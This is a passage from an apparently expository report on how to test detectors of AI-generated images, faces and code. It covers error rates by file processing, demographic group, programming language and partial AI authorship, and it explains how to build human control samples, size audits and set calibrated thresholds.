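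Real files often go through several changes. Gushchin and colleagues applied one to five kinds of processing to each image, and the average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.60. In a separate sample, the mildest version of the processing lowered it from about 0.84 to 0.71, and the harshest lowered it only slightly further, to 0.68. Testers should therefore include lightly processed files as well as heavily processed ones.

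The kind of error also depended on the detector. JPEG and repeated compression made conventional detectors miss many more AI images. After every type of processing, general-purpose models flagged more images as AI, whether they were real or AI-generated, so they caught more AI images but became worse at telling them from real ones.

### Images that circulate as news

Most benchmarks take AI images directly from generators or from people who openly share them. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them exposed by fact-checkers, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. They tested 24 systems: ten conventional detectors, six language models specially trained to examine images, and eight general-purpose models. The table gives each group's average, with its range in brackets.

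| Systems | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 27.6% (15.5–37.7%) | 11.6% (1.7–26.5%) |
| Specially trained models | 38.7% (24.7–66.5%) | 17.8% (3.1–49.5%) |
| General-purpose models | 51.9% (37.2–61.5%) | 5.6% (1.4–16.6%) |

Gemini 3.8 Flash performed best, detecting 60.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. One specially trained model, FakeVLM, detected 66.5% of the AI images but wrongly flagged nearly half the photographs.

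Results on older benchmarks did not predict the results here. The detector PE-518 caught an average of 93% of AI images on eight other collections but only 23% here. Its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, so a tester who checked only for false flags would have missed the drop in detection.

FPRs also varied widely between collections of genuine photographs, even with the threshold fixed at 0.5. CO-SPY flagged 2.5% of the photographs in one collection and 42.8% in another, while Effort's rate ranged from 13.6% to 97.8%. No generator was involved, so the variation must come from differences in subjects, cameras or file processing. This limits what *WildAIGC-Bench* shows about false flags, since 378 of its 638 photographs came from two news organizations' websites.

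A detector can give different results for a screenshot of a post and for the picture inside it. Yu and colleagues tested both versions of 126 AI images. Cropping away the surrounding post raised the conventional detectors' average true positive rate (TPR) by 5 percentage points but lowered the general-purpose models' by 13. On 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the supposed event, the general-purpose models' TPR fell by 45 points. These models had been using the caption and their knowledge of events as well as the picture. Some of these fakes may also have been in their training data, so the models could do worse on new ones.

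### Partly edited photographs

A small edit can change what a photograph appears to prove. In one *WildAIGC-Bench* case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a picture, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard outside a shop had been cleared. None of the 24 systems tested both accepted the original and flagged the edited version.

The benchmark contains 20 such pairs of edits and originals. In 17 of them, most systems accepted both pictures. Gemini did best, getting both right in eight pairs, while PE-518 did so in none. Twenty pairs are too few to estimate precise rates, but the failures are consistent enough to show that the overall TPR doesn't apply to edited photographs.

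The threshold is part of the problem. The detector B-Free gave the edited version a higher score in 13 pairs but classified both pictures correctly in only four of them. A different threshold might separate some of the other nine, though different pairs might need different thresholds. No threshold can separate a pair if the edited version scores no higher than the original.

Some detectors may not examine the altered area. Effort, for example, takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the center of the image without shrinking the image first. That square covers less than 2% of a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels. Testers should therefore record the location and size of each edit.

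*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels in social media feeds, is a useful model for test design. It tested its detector on 100 real and 100 fully generated images, and separately on 100 photographs, each paired with an AI-edited version. Because both images in a pair show the same scene, differences in subject can't explain the result of the paired test.

### Faces and groups of people

Face-forgery detectors look for "deepfakes", images or videos in which software has created or altered a face. Their errors vary with the skin tone, sex and age of the person shown. *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the FPR of Xception, a widely used detector, for six groups defined by sex and race, using the same threshold for all. Xception flagged real faces of Black women more than three times as often as real faces of white men.

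Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, compared ten existing detectors on 329,309 images from the AI-Face collection. All ten had AUROCs between 0.978 and 0.992. For each attribute, the researchers calculated the gap between the highest and lowest group TPRs, did the same for FPRs, and reported the larger gap.

| Attribute | Gap for the ten detectors (percentage points) | Gap for the new method |
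|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 6.5–19.9 | 0.7 |
| Sex | 3.2–6.3 | 0.6 |
| Age | 6.8–47.5 | 1.1 |
| Sex and skin tone combined | 9.6–21.4 | 1.5 |

The detector with the 47.5-point age gap had an AUROC of 0.981, so its overall score did not reveal the gap. The gap could mean that the detector flags many more real images as fake in one age group or that it misses many more fakes, and these problems call for different responses. Testers should report the false-positive rate and the miss rate for every group.

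One likely cause is unbalanced training data. AI-Face has about 485,000 training images of women with medium skin tones but only about 4,600 of men with light skin, a group many testers would not expect to be the smallest. Lu and colleagues suggest that a detector may also treat a person's appearance as evidence of forgery if it mixes the two. Skin tone and face shape appear as broad, smooth patterns, while signs of forgery are usually fine and local.

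The new method of Ezeakunne and colleagues samples the groups equally, penalizes differences in FPR and favors features that work for every group. It reduced the gaps in the table and raised the AUROC to 0.994, so improving fairness did not reduce accuracy in this test. However, the training and test images came from the same collection, and *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that fairness often does not carry over to new datasets. That paper also describes setting a separate threshold for each group, which avoids retraining but requires the user to assign every face to a group.

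Equal false positive rates (FPRs) across groups are not enough by themselves. In a smaller experiment by Ezeakunne and colleagues, a version of the detector trained with the FPR penalty but without the part that favors shared features flagged every image. Its FPR was 100% for every group, so the gap between groups was zero.

General-purpose models can be unreliable on portraits even if they do well on news photographs. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 detected every AI portrait but flagged 22.7% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 68.2% of the real portraits, Llama 4 Maverick 1.5%, and the human participants 14.3%.

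### Choosing the strata

A tester should first divide the images into the kinds the detector will have to check, such as photographs, portraits, paintings, illustrations and text-heavy images. Within each kind, the AI images should come from several current generators, including at least one newer than the detector. Edited photographs should form a separate group, with their originals included among the real images. If the detector will be used on faces, the tester should also report results by skin tone, sex and age, and by combinations of these.

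File condition is the easiest property to test. The tester can take one set of real and AI images, make compressed, resized and screenshot copies of each, and run the detector on the originals and the copies. The real and AI images must go through the same processing. If only the AI images are compressed, the detector's score may reflect the compression.

The evidence has large gaps. The ten art styles in the August study are mostly historical European movements, so its low FPRs don't show that detectors would rarely flag a living digital illustrator's work. The face studies tested forgery detectors, so they don't show whether general image detectors wrongly flag photographs of some groups more often than others. Lay people's errors on receipts and damage photographs don't show how often detectors would misjudge them. Before using a detector on such images, an insurer or a court would have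 to measure its FPR on genuine examples.

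## Testing code across programming languages and kinds of project

A code detector's error rates depend on the programming language, the code's purpose and how much of a file AI wrote. In the largest tests, purpose matters more than language. A detector trained on solutions to programming puzzles can fail on ordinary software in the same language. Detectors also miss most files that a person started and a model finished.

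### How code differs from prose

Programmers have fewer choices than essayists because grammar dictates some tokens and much code is boilerplate, such as license notices and lists of imports, which people copy and models reproduce. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) argues that detection is probably harder for code than for prose because code lacks many of the nuances that a detector could use.

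Boilerplate can also make human code look machine-written. *From Tokens to Files*, an October 2026 study, tested predictability-based detectors on human-written files and files written by people and models together. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.15 and a detector based on probability ranks scored 0.007, so both usually rated the purely human files as more machine-like. The study attributes this to boilerplate. But an AUROC of 0.007 means the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly in the wrong direction, so the groups probably also differ in some way unrelated to AI.

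Automatic formatters, such as Black for Python, remove another clue by rewriting a file's spacing and line breaks in a standard layout. To test how well spacing distinguishes AI-written code from human-written code, the researchers trained a simple classifier on nine measurements of whitespace, such as indentation and the share of blank lines. Its average AUROC was 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

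The study's own detector compares how likely each token is under two versions of a code model, one trained further on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. Erasing the formatting lowered its average AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.80. Removing comments lowered the AUROC by a similar amount, but it cut the TPR at a 1% FPR from 47% to 21%. Code with few comments should therefore be a separate stratum. Erasing the formatting might reduce the TPR just as much, but the study gives no TPR for reformatted files. A company that formats its code automatically should therefore test the detector on formatted files.

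### Language and purpose

In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled DroidCollection, a set of over a million code samples in seven programming languages, including output from 43 models. The samples are of three kinds: general software, solutions to algorithmic problems like those in programming contests, and code for research or data science. To measure how the kind of code affects detection, the researchers trained the same detector on one kind at a time and tested it on all three. The table gives the F1 scores, weighted by the size of the human and AI classes, where guessing would score about 50%.

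| Training code | General software | Algorithmic problems | Research and data science |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software | 99.3% | 53.7% | 76.5% |
| Algorithmic problems | 49.6% | 98.3% | 60.8% |
| Research and data science | 47.0% | 48.0% | 72.6% |
| All three | 99.2% | 98.2% | 87.6% |

Changing the language lowered scores less. Detectors trained on a single language had an average F1 of 87% to 90% across all the languages. They usually did best on languages with syntax similar to that of the training language. For example, the detector trained on C and C++ scored 97% on Java, 74% on Python and 67% on Go.

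In a later benchmark, *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested both changes together. They expanded the collection to two million samples, nine languages and 77 models. They trained detectors only on algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar code. Macro F1 gives the human and AI classes equal weight.

| Test code | Average macro F1 | Standard deviation across detectors |
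|---|---|---|
| Familiar languages and purpose | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| New languages, familiar purpose | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Familiar languages, new purposes | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| New languages and purposes | 0.21 | 0.07 |

When the code's purpose was new to the detectors, changing the programming language as well made almost no difference to their scores. Over the whole test, every detector that the researchers trained scored below random guessing, which got 0.46. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training, got the best score, 0.62, but on a 5% sample.

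Many of these errors were probably false flags. A detector that labelled everything human would score 0.438 on the whole test, which implies that about 78% of the code was human-written. With that mix, a detector that flagged everything as AI would score 0.180, and six of the nine simpler classifiers scored exactly that. Orel and colleagues also examined the samples that every detector got wrong, and all were human code flagged as AI. They found no typical signs of AI in these samples and concluded that the code was unlike the human code in the training data. Explanatory comments, which are rare in contest solutions and common in research code, often made a false flag more likely.

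A vendor's result on contest problems is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a company's web application, even in the same language. Training on similar data doesn't always prevent poor performance. *From Tokens to Files* trained one version of its detector on each benchmark's own training data. Its AUROC was 0.996 on DroidCollection, where the training and test code are alike, but 0.711 on the AICD test with languages and purposes that weren't in the training data.

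### Text detectors applied to code

Some users run code through detectors built for prose, and early results were poor. *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code* (Pan, Shin and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors on Python solutions by people and ChatGPT and found accuracies close to 50%. DroidCollection compares existing detectors more broadly, including two trained on code. The FPRs below are calculated from the share of human samples that each detector classified correctly.

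| Detector | Built for | FPR | Lowest F1 by language | Highest F1 by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Text | 16% | 73% (C#) | 81% (C and C++) |
| GPTZero | Text | 47% | 14% (Go) | 75% (Java) |
| M4 | Text | 60% | 41% (C#) | 64% (JavaScript) |
| GPTSniffer | Code | 35% | 38% (Python) | 80% (Go) |
| CoDet-M4 | Code | 62% | 20% (Go) | 61% (C and C++) |

No language was hard for every detector. Go, for example, was the worst language for GPTZero but the best for GPTSniffer. Orel and colleagues did not exclude code labeled human that was written after AI assistants became popular, so some flags may have been correct. But that can hardly explain FPRs of 47% to 62%, because their own larger detector flagged only 2% of the human samples.

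Fast-DetectGPT is much weaker at a strict threshold, even though it looks like the best choice here. *From Tokens to Files* reports that it caught 6.5% of the samples in DroidCollection that AI had written or altered, at a false positive rate of 1%. On files by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, its AUROC was below 0.4, which is worse than chance. The method relies on AI code being more predictable than human code, but the code these models wrote was not. They had worked from a summary of a human file without seeing the original.

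In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested seven text detectors on about 80,000 files, half written by humans and half by 11 models. Some detectors had high precision and others had high recall, but none had both. The researchers combined five of the detectors into one, which had a precision of 71.6% and a recall of 72.2%. On a balanced test set, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 29%.

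Their explanation of how the combination works is also doubtful. They report that removing the combination's first step raised recall from 72% to almost 100%, but that step can only add flags, so removing it can't raise recall. The version without it must have differed in some other way too.

Wang and colleagues then ran the combined detector on recent changes to 1,000 popular GitHub projects. It flagged 45% of TypeScript files and 25% of Java files, and they attribute the difference to greater use of AI in TypeScript. But if the FPR for Java were close to the overall 29%, the detector could flag 25% of Java files even if people had written all of them. The FPR for TypeScript is unknown because all the human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, before Microsoft released TypeScript in 2012. Estimates of AI-written code by country have the same problem if programmers in different countries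 favor different languages.

### Files by a person and a model

Programmers often ask a model to finish a function or change a few lines. The AI-written code is then short and tends to copy the names and layout of the human code around it. A detector that averages its evidence over the whole file weakens the signal further.

*From Tokens to Files* tested this with 11,773 files that AI had written or altered and 2,541 human files. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The researchers retrained DroidDetect, a detector developed with DroidCollection, on their own data. The last two columns show versions of the study's own detector. One averages its evidence over every token, and the other first scores blocks of eight lines.

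| What the model did | Binoculars | DroidDetect | Average over tokens | Eight-line blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a file from a summary | 0.1% | 67.6% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| The same, using models absent from training | 0.1% | 64.0% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Rewrote a whole human file | 0.1% | 57.2% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Reorganized parts of a human file | 0.5% | 20.2% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| Completed a file that a person began | 0.7% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
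| Filled gaps in a human file | 0.8% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Scoring blocks roughly doubled the TPR both on files that AI had completed and on files where it had filled gaps, but the detector still missed about three quarters of the completed files and almost nine in ten of the gap-filled ones. An unflagged file is therefore very weak evidence that its author used no AI. The study calls its results an upper bound on the performance users would see, because it used few models and prompts and removed some features of real files.

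These misses matter to a team that bans all AI use but may not matter to one that allows small AI edits. Testers should report results separately for fully AI-written files and for each kind of partial use, and record how much of each file AI wrote. The block version caught only 11% when AI had written less than a fifth of a file, compared with 48% when AI had written at least four fifths.

### Files, blocks and lines

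*From Tokens to Files* tested its detector for false positives on 19,445 files from public projects created before 2022. The researchers used thresholds they had already set to flag 1% of a different set of human-written files. Four versions of the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of these 19,445 files, so the thresholds also kept false positives below 1% on files not used to set them. The rates for individual languages varied more.

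| Language | Files | Average over tokens | Sixteen-line blocks | Eight-line blocks | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4,545 | 0.86% | 0.68% | 0.84% | 1.67% |
| Python | 3,038 | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.30% | 0.39% |
| C | 1,721 | 0.41% | 2.21% | 1.51% | 0.58% |
| PHP | 1,125 | 1.42% | 0.00% | 0.44% | 0.71% |
| Dart | 255 | 0.00% | 4.31% | 3.53% | 1.18% |
| Objective-C | 213 | 1.88% | 0.94% | 1.41% | 3.29% |
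| All languages | 19,445 | 0.60% | 0.55% | 0.72% | 0.81% |

The version with the lowest overall FPR had the highest rate for any one language, 4.31% for Dart. It flagged only 11 Dart files, so the exact rate is uncertain, but we would expect one or two at its overall rate. Another version flagged no Dart files. A company that writes mainly in a less common language should therefore test each product on that language, even if the product's overall FPR is very low.

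All these rates are for whole files. Some tools also highlight suspicious passages, and the study measured how often its detector wrongly flagged parts of the same human files. The FPR was 17.3% for single lines, 9.9% for eight-line blocks and 8.9% for sixteen-line blocks. An average human file had about 100 scored lines and 13 eight-line blocks, so about 17 lines or one block would be wrongly flagged. If a reviewer treated a file as partly AI-written whenever any eight-line block was flagged, about three quarters of 13-block human files would be misclassified, assuming errors in different blocks were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain files, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 1%.

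The study attributes the lower FPR for whole files to averaging, but much of the gap could come from how the researchers chose the thresholds. They set the whole-file thresholds for an FPR of 1%, but not the block or line thresholds. They chose the line threshold, for instance, to maximize F1. When they instead chose whole-file thresholds to maximize accuracy, the FPR rose to between 4.7% and 10.0%, about as high as for blocks.

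A threshold can meet its stated false positive rate (FPR) on whole files while the highlights inside those files are wrong far more often. Testers therefore need to treat the unit of analysis as a stratum, with a separate threshold and FPR for each unit that a tool displays.

A stricter threshold would reduce false highlights, but it can't make the detector better at telling human lines from AI ones. The AUROC for lines was 0.93 when a model had completed a file in one long stretch, but 0.60 when it had made scattered changes, typically two lines long.

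### Student code

Beginners in programming courses write short programs, and many of their drafts don't compile. Both of the large benchmarks leave out samples of fewer than six lines and code that software can't parse, so their error rates don't cover such work. This matters when a student is accused of using AI.

A detector trained on code from one course can do very well in that course. Ramachandra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses*, trained one on thousands of beginners' C++ submissions and an equal number of AI solutions, and reached an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99. The course reuses its assignments each term, so teachers who set new assignments can't expect the same result.

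Submissions from before ChatGPT's release give some evidence about false flags. *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses* (2026) reports that its detector flagged almost none of the submissions from a term in 2022 and over 40% of those from a term in 2024. ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022, so the FPR on the 2022 submissions must have been very low.

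In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) examined 42,695 submissions from six spring semesters of a C course at Purdue University. Their tool, also called Argus, checks for unusual style and for features of C that the course has not taught. It also uses the saved history of each assignment, so it has more evidence than a detector that is given only the finished code. For example, it counts bursts in which at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more lines a minute.

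The average score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, compared with 11.9 in 2026. Racovan and colleagues see the low early averages as a sign of a low false positive rate, but they don't report how many students in those years would have scored high enough for review. A few could have done so even with an average near zero. In 2026, staff judged that 267 of 584 students had used AI. They dismissed only four of the 150 highest-scoring cases, but this doesn't independently confirm the scores, because staff saw the same indicators that had produced them.

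Students who have programmed before, or who are repeating the course, seem to be among those most at risk of being wrongly flagged, because they may use features that the class has not reached. So do students who write code in a separate editor and paste it in, which looks like a burst. In the four cases that staff dismissed, the student had either pasted in code and comments from the assignment or used advanced features consistently, as an experienced programmer would. Instructors may also be biased against advanced code. Some interviewed for *Editrail* (2026) were suspicious of code that was unusually advanced or "too beautiful and concise" for a student.

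None of these studies reports FPR by programmers' experience, first language, sex or disability, so it is unknown whether code detectors falsely flag learners of English more often, as some text detectors do. Comments could plausibly cause this bias, because they are prose and detectors can depend heavily on them. A course could test for it by comparing flag rates between groups on assignments from before 2022, with and without the comments.

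## Building control samples and setting thresholds

Because published error rates may not carry over to other work, an institution should test a detector on the kind of work it will check before relying on it. Garland proposes a five-step audit for universities, which would also suit a publisher or a platform:

1. Collect confirmed human work for each stratum, for example by first language, degree program, year of study and type of assignment.
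2. Run the detector on each collection and record the FPR.
3. Run it on AI-made work for the same type of assignment, and report the TPR next to the FPR.
4. Repeat these steps for every type of assignment.
5. Set a threshold for each stratum instead of one for the whole institution, and use the detector only on the strata and assignments where it passes.

Garland doesn't specify a pass mark or a sample size, so the institution has to choose both, preferably before anyone sees a score, because afterwards it can nearly always find a standard that the detector meets. A university might require, for example, a TPR of at least 50% and strong evidence that the FPR is below 1%.

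As in tests on images, the AI-made work in the third step should come from several current models. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested a detector based on log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a text's tokens are. At the same threshold, the detector caught 61% of 200-token passages by Llama and about 12% of those by Mistral. The AI-made sample can be smaller than the human one, since testers don't need to know a TPR to a fraction of a percent. If a detector catches 80% of 200 independent texts, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.

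### Finding work of known human origin

A control sample is content known to be human-made, which a tester uses to measure the FPR. Archives are usually the cheapest source. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drew human text from 18 datasets in eight fields, including medicine, legislation and news, and kept only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Code and images need an earlier cut-off, because coding assistants and image generators were in use before ChatGPT.

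Assignments, house styles and subjects change, so archived essays from 2019 may not resemble those a university receives now. Age alone may matter less than a change of genre. Smirnov compared human texts from a 14-year span at the same level of formality and found no change in how often his detector wrongly flagged formal writing.

An archive may also be in the detector's training data, which could make the measured FPR too low. Smirnov's detector showed little sign of this, flagging 4.5% of the human answers it was trained on and 4.9% of similar answers it hadn't seen. But vendors rarely disclose their training data, so unpublished work, such as old essays in a university's own files, is safer than a public dataset.

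Supervised writing gives strong evidence that a person wrote the text, and it can come from current students. But timed exams produce shorter and less revised prose than coursework, so a false positive rate measured on exams may not apply to coursework. Kirichenko suggests that part of a measured gap between groups may come from the conditions under which each group usually writes, such as a formal register or a rigid template. Testers should therefore match these conditions across groups, as well as the topics.

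A tester who commissions new work can choose the assignment, the length and the mix of writers and, with the writers' consent, ask about their first language or any disability. Commissioning is often the only way to get enough work from a small group. But volunteers may not write like the people the detector will check, and paid writers have an incentive to use AI to save time. Supervising the writers, or having them use software that records their drafting, reduces the risk that they use AI.

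Even a little undetected AI use can badly distort the result. Suppose a detector has an FPR of 0.5% and a TPR of 80%, and AI wrote 2% of a supposedly human sample. The detector will flag

(0.98 × 0.5%) + (0.02 × 80%) = 2.1%

of the sample, about four times its true FPR. A tester who set a threshold on this sample would make it too strict, and the detector would miss more AI-made work. Deleting every flagged text from the sample would be worse. It would also delete all the false flags, and the measured FPR would be zero. The tester should instead look for other evidence about the flagged texts, such as drafts, or check the result against an archive of the same genre.

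All these faults matter because the people in the control sample stand in for the people the detector will judge. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed detector and threshold, the FPR in use can exceed the FPR on the control population by at most the total variation distance between the control population's writing and the human writing the detector will judge. If that distance is 0.03, a control FPR of 1% guarantees only that the FPR in use is no more than 4%. Testers can't establish the distance from a small sample of new work, so they have to keep it low by matching the control sample to the work as closely as possible.

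### How many items a claim needs

If a detector's FPR is p, the chance that it flags none of n independent human items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the FPR is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n.

If a detector makes no false flags on 50 items, the result supports only a claim that its FPR is below 6%. With 300 items, the result supports a claim of below 1%, and with 3,000, below 0.1%. Mandap and colleagues calculate the exact minimum for the 0.1% claim as 2,995 items.

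Each false flag raises the number of items the tester needs. These figures are approximate:

| False flags found | Items needed for "below 1%" | Items needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The minimum sample of 300 human items is a poor choice for an audit because good detectors will often fail. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, which requires flagging none of the 300. With 2,000 items, up to 12 false flags would still support an FPR below 1%, and the same detector would pass about four times in five.

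The tester must also fix the sample size before seeing the results. Someone who keeps adding texts until the upper limit drops below 1% will sometimes reach that point by chance, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. Mandap and colleagues point out that an audit needs a different statistical method if its results determine when it stops.

The arithmetic assumes independent items, and several texts by one author aren't independent. If a detector reacts to someone's habitual phrasing, it will tend to flag many of that person's texts or none of them. A common approximation is

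effective number of texts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of texts per author and r is the correlation between false flags on two texts by the same author. Take 300 texts, five from each of 60 authors. If r is 0.5, they count as 100 independent texts, and a clean result supports "below 3%", not "below 1%". If the detector always treats an author's texts alike, they count as 60, and the upper limit is 5%.

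A sample with no false flags gives no information about r. The simplest solution is to take one text from each author, as Chambers and Kelley did with Reddit posts. Several texts per author are still useful for separately checking whether a detector repeatedly flags the same people falsely.

Texts from one website share an editor, a template and often the same extraction errors, so 300 articles from one site mainly show how the detector treats that site. Passages cut from one document have the same problem. Janga and Zhan therefore kept all passages from a document together when they split their texts into one set for choosing thresholds and another for testing them.

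### Setting a threshold for a chosen FPR

Some products give only a label, so the institution can measure their error rates but not adjust them. If a product gives a score, the institution can choose its own threshold. It then needs two samples of human-written text, one to set the threshold and another to check it, because a threshold usually looks better on the texts used to set it.

Several recent methods set the threshold by conformal calibration, which relies on ranks. The tester scores m human texts. For each new text, the tester counts how many of these calibration texts score at least as high and calculates

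p = (1 + that count) ÷ (m + 1).

The detector flags the new text if p is no greater than the chosen FPR. With 999 calibration texts and a chosen FPR of 1%, it flags a text only if nine or fewer of them score at least as high. If a new human text comes from the same population as the calibration texts, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 texts (setting ties aside), so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being flagged. The method works with any score and doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. It needs at least 99 calibration texts for an FPR of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

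These minimums are too small in practice. The guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration samples, so a single sample can give a worse threshold. In Janga and Zhan's simulations with a target of 1%, thresholds from 100 calibration texts mostly gave FPRs between 0.02% and 3.7%. The range was 0.5% to 1.8% with 1,000 texts and 0.6% to 1.4% with 2,000. The institution can use the separate audit sample to check whether its threshold gives an FPR far from the target.

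The guarantee also holds only for the mix of texts in the calibration sample. Janga and Zhan set a threshold for an FPR of 5% on 50-token passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews combined. The log-likelihood detector then flagged 13.2% of the human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, calibrated Binoculars on one collection at a time and tested it on others. Calibration on a single genre, such as news or scientific abstracts, generally gave higher FPRs than calibration on a varied collection. In a more extreme example from Smirnov, a public detector flagged 56% of formal essays at a threshold meant to give an FPR of 1%.

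A guaranteed FPR does not guarantee a useful TPR. At a threshold that held the FPR on *New York Times* journalism to 1%, one detector in Smirnov's tests caught no AI text. Some detectors can't reach a low FPR. Dugan and colleagues could not get ZeroGPT's FPR below 16.9% at any threshold they tried. This can happen when a detector gives its maximum score to many human texts, since no threshold can then separate them from AI texts with the same score.

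Staff may run several detectors on one text, or check it section by section, and act on any flag. Five independent checks, each with an FPR of 1%, would together flag 4.9% of human texts. Mandap and colleagues prove that two methods can keep the total at 1%. The institution can divide the permitted 1% among its planned checks, but with 12 equal shares it would need at least 1,199 calibration documents. Alternatively, it can run all the checks on each calibration document and set the threshold from each document's most suspicious result, which requires at least 99 documents. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much AI text either method would catch.

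### One threshold or several

A single threshold can work badly when texts differ in length. Janga and Zhan chose thresholds to target a 5% false positive rate on 200-token passages, then applied them to 10-token passages. Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the short human-written passages, while the log-likelihood detector flagged 1.0%.

The increase for Binoculars has a simple cause. Its score behaves roughly like an average over tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more, so more human passages exceed the threshold by chance. If the average human score is the same at every length, a threshold set at length n₀ has an FPR at length n of about

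1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the distance from the average human score at length n₀ to the threshold, in standard deviations. For an FPR of 1%, z is 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the FPR rises to 12.2%. Log-likelihood behaves differently because short human passages also have lower scores on average, which more than offsets the wider spread.

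Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average FPR to about 5% for all three detectors that Janga and Zhan tested. Short passages were still hard to classify, and Binoculars caught only 10.5% of AI-made passages at 10 tokens, compared with 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that withholds a detector's verdicts at a given length unless its TPR at that length could plausibly reach a chosen minimum. Only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified with a minimum of 50%, and no detector qualified at any length with a minimum of 80%. A university could use the same rule in Garland's last step to decide where to stop using a detector.

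When texts vary more widely in length, separate thresholds can also catch more AI text. Zhu and colleagues limited the FPR to 0.5% and compared one threshold for all texts with a threshold for each range of lengths. With separate thresholds, Binoculars' TPR rose from 74% to 84% on their own dataset and from 24% to 73% on another. In *READER* (2026), most existing detectors were also more accurate with a threshold for each genre than with one for all genres. However, that study chose the thresholds on the test texts themselves, which favors separate thresholds.

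Invented figures show what an institution gains and loses. Suppose a detector scores texts in a varied style and a plain style, with these results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | FPR, varied style | TPR, varied style | FPR, plain style | TPR, plain style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1% | 90% | 12% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 70% | 1% | 60% |

The institution receives 9,000 human and 900 AI-made texts in the varied style, and 1,000 human and 100 AI-made texts in the plain style.

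| Policy | False flags, varied style | False flags, plain style | AI-made texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all | 90 | 120 | 905 |
| 0.9 for all | 9 | 10 | 690 |
| 0.7 for varied style, 0.9 for plain style | 90 | 10 | 870 |

Separate thresholds give both styles an FPR of 1% and catch almost as many AI-made texts as the lenient common threshold. They also produce 100 false flags, compared with 19 under the strict common threshold. If a flag could lead to an accusation, the strict common threshold of 0.9 may be the better policy, even though it gives the two styles unequal FPRs. An institution should treat 1% as a maximum for each stratum, and shouldn't raise one stratum's FPR to 1% just to match another's.

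Separate thresholds also leave a difference in TPR. Under the third policy, the detector catches 90% of AI-made texts in the varied style and 60% in the plain style. People who use AI and write plainly are more likely to escape detection, which honest competitors may reasonably see as unfair.

*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairOPT, an algorithm that automatically sets a separate threshold for each group of texts. The researchers sorted texts into 60 groups by length, formality, positive or negative sentiment, and a model's estimate of the writer's personality. FairOPT then adjusted each group's threshold to improve accuracy and F1, with the gaps between groups determining when it stopped. Across nine detectors and three datasets, the average gap between the highest and lowest group false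 positive rates fell from 95 percentage points to 43, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

A gap of 43 points is still far too large for a decision about a person, and an accuracy of 63% is poor on a dataset where guessing would score 50%. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The test set had 4,779 texts, or about 40 human texts per group if the groups were equal in size, so FPRs could vary widely by chance. FairOPT's thresholds were mostly above 0.96, while the single thresholds it was compared with were 0.5 and 0.29. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using stricter thresholds, and a comparison with a single threshold of about 0.97 would have shown how much the separate ones added.

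### Equal error rates or equal precision

An institution might want a detector to wrongly flag honest writers equally often in every group (equal FPRs), and might also want a flag to be equally reliable for every group (equal precision). When groups differ in how much they use AI, an imperfect detector generally can't achieve both while also catching the same share of AI-made work in each group.

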